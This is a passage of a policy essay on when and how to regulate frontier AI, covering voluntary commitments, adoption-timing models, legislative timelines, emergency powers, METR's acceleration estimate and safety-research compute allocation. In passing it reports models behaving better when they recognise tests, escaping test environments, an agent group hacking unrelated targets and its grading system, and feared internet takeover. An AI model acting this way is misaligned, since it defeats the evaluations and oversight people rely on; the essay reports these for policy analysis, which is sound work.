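*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the most careful theoretical case for commitments. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* an accident wipes out everything it has won. Developers play many such races and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

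In this model, two developers who both ignore safety win prizes *s* times as often but keep only a share 1 − *p* of them. Together they do better than two safe developers if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or equivalently if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the two benefit as a group from taking the risk when *p* is below 33%.

An individual developer has a further reason to be reckless, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Suppose that a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and gets almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer shares the prize only with an unsafe rival, and it works faster but risks an accident. A developer does better by working safely only if *p*, the risk of an accident, is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78% when *s* is 1.5.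 Between 33% and 78%, the only range in which the developers need rules, recklessness spreads even though they would all be better off working safely.

A penalty for every unsafe act can help in that middle range, but an effective penalty also stops developers from taking risks below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by penalising recklessness only in the middle range, but early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk well enough to do so.

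Under the proposed solution, each developer can offer to work safely before a race, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. Developers are free to refuse and take risks, but those who accept and then cheat face a penalty. When the risk is low, most developers refuse. When it is in the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy is to work safely with a partner who has agreed to, punish that partner for cheating, and race against anyone who refuses. Refusing then brings no advantage, because the other developer races too. At higher risks, developers work safely without an agreement.

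The result depends on how effective the penalty is. In the main examples, it cuts the speed of a company that breaks its word from 1.5 to 0.5, so that company would fall far behind one that kept its word. When punishment is less effective, developers who promise safety and then ignore it start to survive. The penalty can come from the other party or from an outside institution, and legal contracts are one proposed way to impose it. American nuclear operators discipline one another through their institute, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without effective sanctions.

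The White House accord has no penalty, so the model gives no reason to expect it to work. California's SB 53 comes closer to an enforceable promise because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a fine of $1 million would hardly slow a company that spends billions on computing. The result supports enforceable promises over a blanket rule, but not over law, since it may take a court to enforce them.

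A more important limitation for catastrophic risk is that an accident in the model harms only the reckless developer, which loses its winnings. "Better for the group" therefore means better for the developers. If the accident also harmed outsiders by 100 times the value of the prize, like the $10 trillion accident in the earlier race for $100 billion, the results would change sharply. With *s* still at 1.5, the level of risk below which recklessness benefits developers and outsiders taken together would fall from 33% to about 0.3%. This would eliminate almost the whole range of risk in which over-regulation is a concern in the model. The developers also learn by repeating the race, which they couldn't do if the first accident prevented any further races.

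The case for self-governance is stronger for ordinary AI products, where mistakes mostly hurt the company and its customers, and developers can learn from them. For frontier AI, the most useful lesson is that a promise that binds each company only if its rivals also accept it avoids the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. Altman and Brockman's proposal is conditional in this way, but it still lacks a reliable measure and a penalty.

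### Whether the leading company should set the pace

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and proposed common rules for AI companies in democracies, as well as coordination with China. Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company winning the race should not write the rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants to require of others, and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic had changed its pause commitment seven months earlier, which makes that worry hard to dismiss.

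An equal slowdown can also favour the leader, because whoever is ahead stays ahead if every company has to improve at the same rate. Altman and Musk, whose companies would be trying to catch up, nevertheless responded favourably to the essay. They may have other motives, but their support makes it less likely that the plan serves only Anthropic.

Karpf's most specific objection is to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

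The comparison is only partly fair to METR. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron, whereas donors pay for METR's work. METR's October review was also harsher than one would expect from a captured auditor, and Anthropic let it be published. But a better-paid job can still tempt an auditor, and METR still depends on Anthropic for access. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord will be closer to Karpf's example, because the companies they examine will choose them.

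Defenders of voluntary steps reply that these steps test what a law could later require. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters after signing the accord that "this is a start." The history of safety frameworks supports this view. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily in 2023, and within three years Europe and California had built legal duties around them. Embedded evaluators may also go from voluntary to legally required, since both Amodei's five principles and the SAFE AI Act would require something like them. Legislators can now learn from a working example how much access evaluators need and which redactions companies demand.

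The accord could develop in the same way. The White House has considered giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House AI task force, which oversees the accord, has also commissioned a report on the risks and told one of its vice chairs to set up a way to report incidents, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The risk report and the incident reports could give Congress information it lacks.

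But a trial does not automatically lead to a law. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the 2023 promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order, but the next administration rescinded it, and Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. Duball describes the 2026 accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The accord could delay the rules it is supposed to test if legislators treat it as a reason to wait.

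A voluntary trial also includes only companies that are willing to take part. Anthropic's experience can show that a company can afford evaluators and work with them on site. It shows much less about companies that don't want evaluators, where a legal requirement would matter most. Such a company might give them little to do, hide important discussions from them and redact whatever it could.

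## When to legislate: before or after the risks are understood

A legislature that acts before anyone understands a technology may guard against the wrong danger, but if it waits, companies and customers may come to depend on the technology too heavily to change it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

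In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his proposals for getting around it. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. He also preferred many small units to a few huge ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in the opposite direction, with a few companies training ever larger models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

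AI is also at both stages of the dilemma at once. Businesses already depend on it, while the danger of losing control of a much more capable system is still largely a forecast. Waiting may not show whether that forecast is right. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than in Collingridge's version, and cites other scholars who stress uncertainty more than timing.

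### What society gains by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the value of delaying the adoption of a new technology. In the model, an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the industries using it suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

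An industry should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the period ahead, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times everything it would then lose.

In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety in this example. One such year lowers the 20% chance only to about 19%, and 20 years lower it to about 8%.

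Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each industry's use according to the harm it might do to others. If regulators can't tailor the tax, they could ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until it has a good safety record.

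The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable, because the example assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by waiting at first. The model also concerns how widely people use a technology, whereas a frontier AI system could escape while only its developer has it, and keeping AI out of hospitals would not prevent that. The argument applies to the development of frontier AI only if building a more capable system may itself be irreversible.

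### What society learns from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger equally fast however many industries use it. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if people can discover the harm only through use. In his model, the chance of noticing a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

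Suppose a technology in full use would bring $1 billion in benefits a year, but there is a 28% chance that it would also do $4 billion in damage a year. The expected damage is $1.12 billion a year, so for a single year it isn't worth using. Over two years, the best policy depends on how people learn about the damage and whether they can reverse the decision to use the technology. The table gives that policy and its expected gain, ignoring interest.

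| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only from use | Adopt everywhere at once: $600 million | Adopt in about two-fifths of the economy: $34 million |
| A year of laboratory work gives the answer | Wait a year: $720 million | Wait a year: $720 million |

If people can find out whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and can reverse its adoption, adopting it everywhere loses an expected $120 million in the first year, but they find out. There is a 72% chance that it isn't harmful, in which case society gains $1 billion in the second year. If adoption is irreversible, adopting the technology everywhere would lose $240 million on average, and only a limited trial is worth the risk. If laboratory research can show whether the technology is harmful, using it early only adds risk.

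When to legislate on frontier AI depends heavily on how companies supply their models. If a chatbot runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours, and real users find faults that testers miss. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Loss of control may also be irreversible, and Gans does not claim that his argument covers it. He addresses job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general AI than today's.

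Gans thinks laboratory work is reliable when the test resembles real use, as it often does for medicines, and less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Tests are also less reliable when a model recognises them and behaves better during them.

Despite their disagreement, the two papers give reasons to pass some rules early. Companies can hide both incidents and laboratory results, so a duty to report them helps whether regulators learn more from use or from laboratories. Restrictions are most valuable before a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help to make a weapon. If a company can easily stop a use, a legislature can more safely observe its effects before deciding whether to restrict it.

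Gans also recommends funding AI designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Donors could pay for work on these designs without waiting for a legislature.

### How long AI laws have taken

Laws also take time to pass and then to apply. The table compares four cases with the number of major models OpenAI released in the same months. The count leaves out smaller or faster versions of the same model and models only for coding.

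| Law | Proposed | Passed | Applies from | Months from proposal to application | OpenAI models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 | 7 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | At least 8 so far |
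| SAFE AI Act, most measures | November 2026 (outline) | Not passed | 18 months after it becomes law | At least 18 | About 9 in 18 months at the 2025 rate |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them over the following years. If the EU had finished sooner, the law might have missed frontier AI almost entirely. The delay gave legislators time to learn more, but it also left the most capable models without binding European rules while they spread around the world. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

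Other parts of the Act will take longer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed a one-year delay, to August 2028, for the rules on AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The rules on hiring would then take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

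SB 53 looks fast partly because California had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The state took almost 23 months from that bill's introduction to bring a frontier AI law into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in three months, but the governor took another six to sign it and obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law. The companies then had a year to prepare.

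If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, which would be quick for Congress, most of it would apply from January 2029. Congress can draft quickly. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors turned the core of a 269-page discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. But passing a bill is harder, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that disagreements over definitions and scope, which can seem minor, have often obstructed legislation.

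Counting model releases overstates how quickly some rules go out of date. A duty to report accidents or protect whistleblowers works much the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. A rule that names a particular test, training cost or amount of computing is more likely to go out of date, because each new model may change what that test or figure means.

### Waiting for proof of harm

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants officials to demonstrate a problem before they regulate. Its *Rules for Robots* draws on the procedures that American agencies are supposed to follow. Agencies should show that a market has failed, define the result they want, and list and rank the ways to achieve it. The problem should be substantial and usually systemic, so a few striking anecdotes aren't enough. The institute fears what a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready!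 Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials choose a solution before they understand the problem.

This is good advice for many uses of AI. If a hiring program discriminates, investigators can measure the bias, find its cause, compare remedies and compensate the victims. The same procedure works badly for a disaster that has never happened, because it may be impossible to prove the danger before the disaster occurs. The institute partly accepts this. It says that existential risks may need special, more aggressive solutions, and that they deserve priority once somebody shows that the danger is large enough.

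Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued for the SAFE AI Act by saying that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office. Such incidents show that developers sometimes fail to contain their models, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely. A reasonable standard of proof would count such failures as evidence, just as aviation regulators learn from near misses.

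Some politicians would require a much stronger case for legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down on their own if they want to. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that existing law already gave the government tremendous power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

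### Preparing now and regulating later

In their April 2026 essay "Radical Optionality", Winter and Bullock seek a middle course between waiting and strict regulation. They assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody can predict its dangers well. They also assume that government will eventually have to oversee such a technology and will need years to build the capacity to do so competently. They therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to impose good ones if they become necessary.

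In practice, companies would report privately to a federal agency and publish less sensitive information. Auditors would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who revealed serious dangers. Governments would also hire more experts, test more models and help companies protect their weights from theft. Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money and political effort that governments devote to this work. Britain gives its AI institute about ten times as much funding as the United States gives CAISI, but they think even Britain spends far less than the stakes justify.

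They expect the burden on industry to be tiny. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

They oppose stricter rules largely because attempts to predict technology have a poor record. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated digital home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law irrelevant. They also reject the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any risky technology until its maker proved it safe. They argue that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so stopping it carries risks too.

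This programme is sensible if the government has enough time. But most of the specific measures would help an agency discover a dangerous model without letting it stop one. The agency might then have to ask Congress for new powers, and Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Somebody would also have to decide when to move from preparation to stronger regulation. Winter and Bullock say stronger regulation may become necessary once truly transformative AI is imminent or under way, and people disagree about whether it already is.

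After an intervention later in 2026, LawAI, the legal research institute where Winter and Bullock work, complained that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise and had improvised a heavy-handed response. The government had used powers not designed for frontier AI and given the affected company no due process. LawAI wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible. A government without suitable powers may therefore still intervene, but with less warning and fewer safeguards for companies.

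### Legislating now and revising later

Supporters of immediate legislation accept that parts of a law will go out of date but don't think that is a reason to wait. Even a law that becomes useless after four years gives four years of protection. Postponing it makes sense only if a later law would be easier to keep current, or if an outdated one would do more harm than good. Since AI is changing faster each year, legislators in 2029 may find it harder to write a lasting rule than legislators in 2026.

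Suppose a law costs the industry $1 billion a year and is useless after four years. To justify the $4 billion, it would have to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.04 percentage points over that period. That is a small reduction to expect from a law that does anything useful, but nobody can measure such a small change in a risk that is itself a guess. The calculation also leaves out the value of products that the law delays, which could easily exceed the cost of paperwork. The case is therefore much clearer for cheap duties, such as independent tests and incident reports, than for a long halt.

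Winter and Bullock use SB 1047 to show how quickly a legal definition can become outdated. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

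The example is a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it first appears. DeepSeek's cost figure left out earlier experiments and the price of its chips, and the largest American developers would still have crossed the bill's threshold with their next models. The bill would therefore have covered the companies most likely to build the first model with a new danger, but missed a capable model from a company behind them. Missing such a model matters more for misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards.

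An outdated law can also do harm. Companies may build departments around a test that no longer measures anything useful, and officials may keep enforcing it because it is still the law. Regulation tends to persist once in place, so people who want to legislate now have to show how the law will change.

### Laws designed to change

A legislature can set the purpose of a law and let an agency update the technical details. The EU lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk. California's technology department reviews SB 53's definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European method is faster, but the Californian one keeps the decision with elected politicians and gives companies more certainty about which rules they will face next year.

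Agencies can't update every part of a law. The EU's law regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. In the United States, the Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress can give to agencies, and a court could strike down a vague instruction to keep AI safe. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say it is "built to adapt", so they will need to define the regulator's powers carefully.

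Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. For example, the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would limit preemption to three years, according to Roll Call. An earlier proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If a federal override of state law expires, the states regain their powers even if Congress does nothing. But a safety duty on companies ends unless Congress renews it in time, and a small group of opponents may be able to block renewal. A safer design would keep the duty in force and require the regulator to review it every year or two.

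Emergency powers allow a government to act before it has written detailed standards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order them shut down. In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

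Numbers help a court check whether an official has abused the power. But the "imminently" requirement is hard to meet when nobody fully understands the model. Officials might have good evidence that a model could evade human control and still be unable to say when it would do so, or how many people it would hurt. The power would then be hardest to use when the risks are poorly understood, which is the situation that makes early legislation attractive.

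Winter and Bullock left emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials were abusing wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need to do much the same in a real emergency. A power that lapses after a few weeks unless a judge renews it would reduce the risk of abuse while still letting the government act quickly.

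The most promising design makes each legal duty take effect when tests show that a model has reached a set capability threshold. Companies' own safety frameworks work this way, but under the law a company could not move the threshold after its model had crossed it. Legislators would not have to agree on whether or when a model will reach the threshold. If no model ever did, companies would pay only for the tests, which answers much of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's objection. The duty would already exist if a model did reach it, so nobody would have to wait 51 months for a new one. Legislators could still base the choice of who must run the tests on the amount of computing used in training.

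However, such triggers depend on accurate measurement. Without a reliable test of a model's aims, a law on loss of control would have to use a substitute, such as how much AI research the model can do without people. Legislators could set that trigger now, but they would have to choose the threshold before anyone knew how much automation was safe.

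## Whether more time or more research buys more safety

A law that slows AI development gives safety researchers more time, while a donation pays for more researchers to work in the time available. Which helps more depends heavily on how many years are left. In November 2026, new evidence suggested there may be fewer than many people had assumed.

### How fast AI is improving

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised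 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Since Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, readers have to rely mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

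METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the present speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about messier work.

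Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra's estimate is higher because the easy ideas also run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelvefold.

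Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had, but based this on what it expected from future models.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But by the end of November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). He may have meant only that AI now helps with much of the work, which can be true without a measurable speed-up. DeepMind also had a reason to sound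 confident, because the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

Forecasts now span more than a decade. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's internal figures and gets nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even short-range forecasts have been wrong. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

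People use fast progress to argue for both law and research. If AI could overtake human experts within two years, the research may not be finished in time, and only a law or an agreement can give researchers more time. But the law may not be ready either, given the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, while a grant can pay for work next month. An extra year adds a tenth to the time available if ten years are left, and doubles it if only one is left. Faster progress therefore makes each extra year more valuable, but also harder to obtain before it is needed.

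### A simple model of time and researchers

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an essay posted on LessWrong in late 2024, estimates alignment progress as very roughly T × √N, where T is the time left before superhuman AI and N is the number of trained researchers. Under this formula, doubling the time doubles progress, but doubling the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.4, because some steps have to wait for others. The essay's writers had drafted an open letter asking for more alignment funding, and they proposed the formula after a commenter objected that stopping dangerous AI mattered more.

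Suppose 100 researchers have ten years. The formula gives 10 × √100, or 100 units of progress. The essay assumes that if a law doubled the time to 20 years, the field could also train twice as many researchers. Progress would then be 20 × √200, or about 283 units. If donors doubled the funding instead, 200 researchers would have ten years and would make about 141 units. To match the delay with money alone, donors would have to pay for 800 researchers.

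This favours time, but the essay's guesses about cost favour research. They put world spending on AI safety at up to $0.2 billion a year and United States spending on AI at $300 billion. Doubling the time might require a ten-year delay and cost the companies $5 trillion, and the companies were already fighting regulation successfully. Raising safety spending eightfold, to $1.6 billion a year, could replace the delay and would add only $14 billion over the same ten years. On these guesses, the delay would cost about 350 times as much as the extra safety spending.

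Those figures are now out of date. The donors in Manifund's list expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, which is more than the amount requested in the essay, although some of it pays for policy work. The money has not yet produced eight times as many trained researchers, because people take years to train and some of it goes to higher salaries and computing. Even if it had, faster AI progress might have halved the time available, and eight times the researchers with half the time would make only 1.4 times the progress that the field was on course for in 2024.

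The cost of a delay has also changed. If 18 months are left, a delay of another 18 months would double the time. At the essay's rate of $500 billion per year of delay, that would cost $750 billion, compared with $5 trillion for stopping for a decade. The true figure is probably higher, since companies now spend far more than they did in 2024, but it could still be far below the cost of a decade-long stop.

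Nobody has measured how much alignment research speeds up when more people do it. The square root is an exponent of 0.5, and other values would change the answer a lot. If the exponent is *a*, matching a doubling of time takes 2^(1 + 1/*a*) times the funding.

| Exponent | Progress if time doubles | Progress if funding doubles | Funding needed to match the extra time | Yearly cost, starting from $1.85 billion |
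|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 32 times | $59 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 8 times | $15 billion |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 1.7 times | 5 times | $9 billion |

A low exponent fits research in which each discovery depends on the last, while a high one fits work that people can divide up, such as testing many models for many faults. Alignment probably includes both kinds of work. The essay links to a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, who writes in its title that alignment researchers "don't (seem to) stack".

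The model overstates the benefit of delay in one respect. It doubles the number of researchers along with the time at no cost, but somebody would have to pay the new ones. If nobody did, doubling the time would only double progress, and matching that would take four times the funding instead of eight. The model also leaves out how much progress is enough. If alignment needs slightly more than researchers are on course to achieve, a larger grant budget could make up the difference, but if it needs a hundred times more, neither option in the table comes close.

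### Amodei's case for slowing down now

The essay's full formula also includes how productive alignment work is, given the AI that exists at the time. The arithmetic above leaves this factor out, but Amodei's argument for pacing depends on it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the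 risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

The record of safety research mostly supports him. In 2023 researchers could study the reasoning that models wrote out when asked to, but models trained to reason at length before answering arrived only in late 2024. Nobody in 2023 could have studied a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Amodei describes agents that hacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. In 2023 researchers had to imagine most of the misbehaviour they studied, but incidents like this give them real cases to explain.

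But legislatures and regulators could have used the time too, since their pace depends little on how capable the models are. If today's models had arrived a year later, the European Commission would have been able to fine their developers from the start, and New York's law would have been in force. New alignment researchers could also have trained during that year. A pause in 2023 might have delayed today's models by less than the length of the pause, since chips and methods would have kept improving, but Amodei is too quick to treat the time as worthless.

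His argument also needs a reason to slow down now rather than later. Next year's models will be better research subjects than this year's, so someone could always argue for waiting. AISI's results on monitoring provide one reason not to wait. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways and still write down much of their reasoning, but they are getting better at working without writing it down, so the next models may be harder to study. Amodei adds another reason. In September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the period in which a slowdown would be both useful and early enough is short.

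### How to divide the computing power

Amodei does not estimate how much risk an extra year would remove. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives numbers for one scenario and asks what safety researchers would need besides time. The scenario begins when AI can automate programming and, if nobody slows down, ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top experts. The chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also reports results for a 25% chance.

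A frontier company can use its computing power to serve customers, to make its models more capable or to make them safer. In the scenario, the company starts by using 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps AI advancing on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays AI's progress.

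In the scenario, each month with a powerful model carries some danger, and so does each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers from then on by the same proportion. A delay gives that knowledge more time to build up before each step, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer.

In the best plan that Gan found without a delay, more than a third of all computing power goes to safety research at the start, and the share returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. All of it comes from computing power that would have served customers, who lose about two months' worth of service out of the 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder version. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, and *H* falls by about 49% in both versions. Timing matters, because spreading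 the same sacrifice evenly over the 18 months would lower the chance only from 75% to 58%.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe for larger sacrifices by customers, with and without slower capability research. The last two columns differ in what happens to the computing power freed when capability research finishes. If customers can use it, a delay makes them wait longer for it and is therefore a larger sacrifice.

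| Service that customers give up | Safety research with no slowdown | Slowdown also allowed, customers can use the freed computing power | Slowdown also allowed, customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 14.5% |

Well-timed safety research provides almost all of the risk reduction available for a modest sacrifice, and a slowdown adds almost nothing. If the sacrifice is large, slowing down can halve the remaining risk, and even then it delays each stage of capability by at most about five months.

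These percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's assumptions, and are not forecasts. Gan's most important assumption is that safety research works. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would reduce danger by less than taking the same computing power from customers, because the extra months of exposure would add more risk than the research removed. If safety researchers learned nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger.

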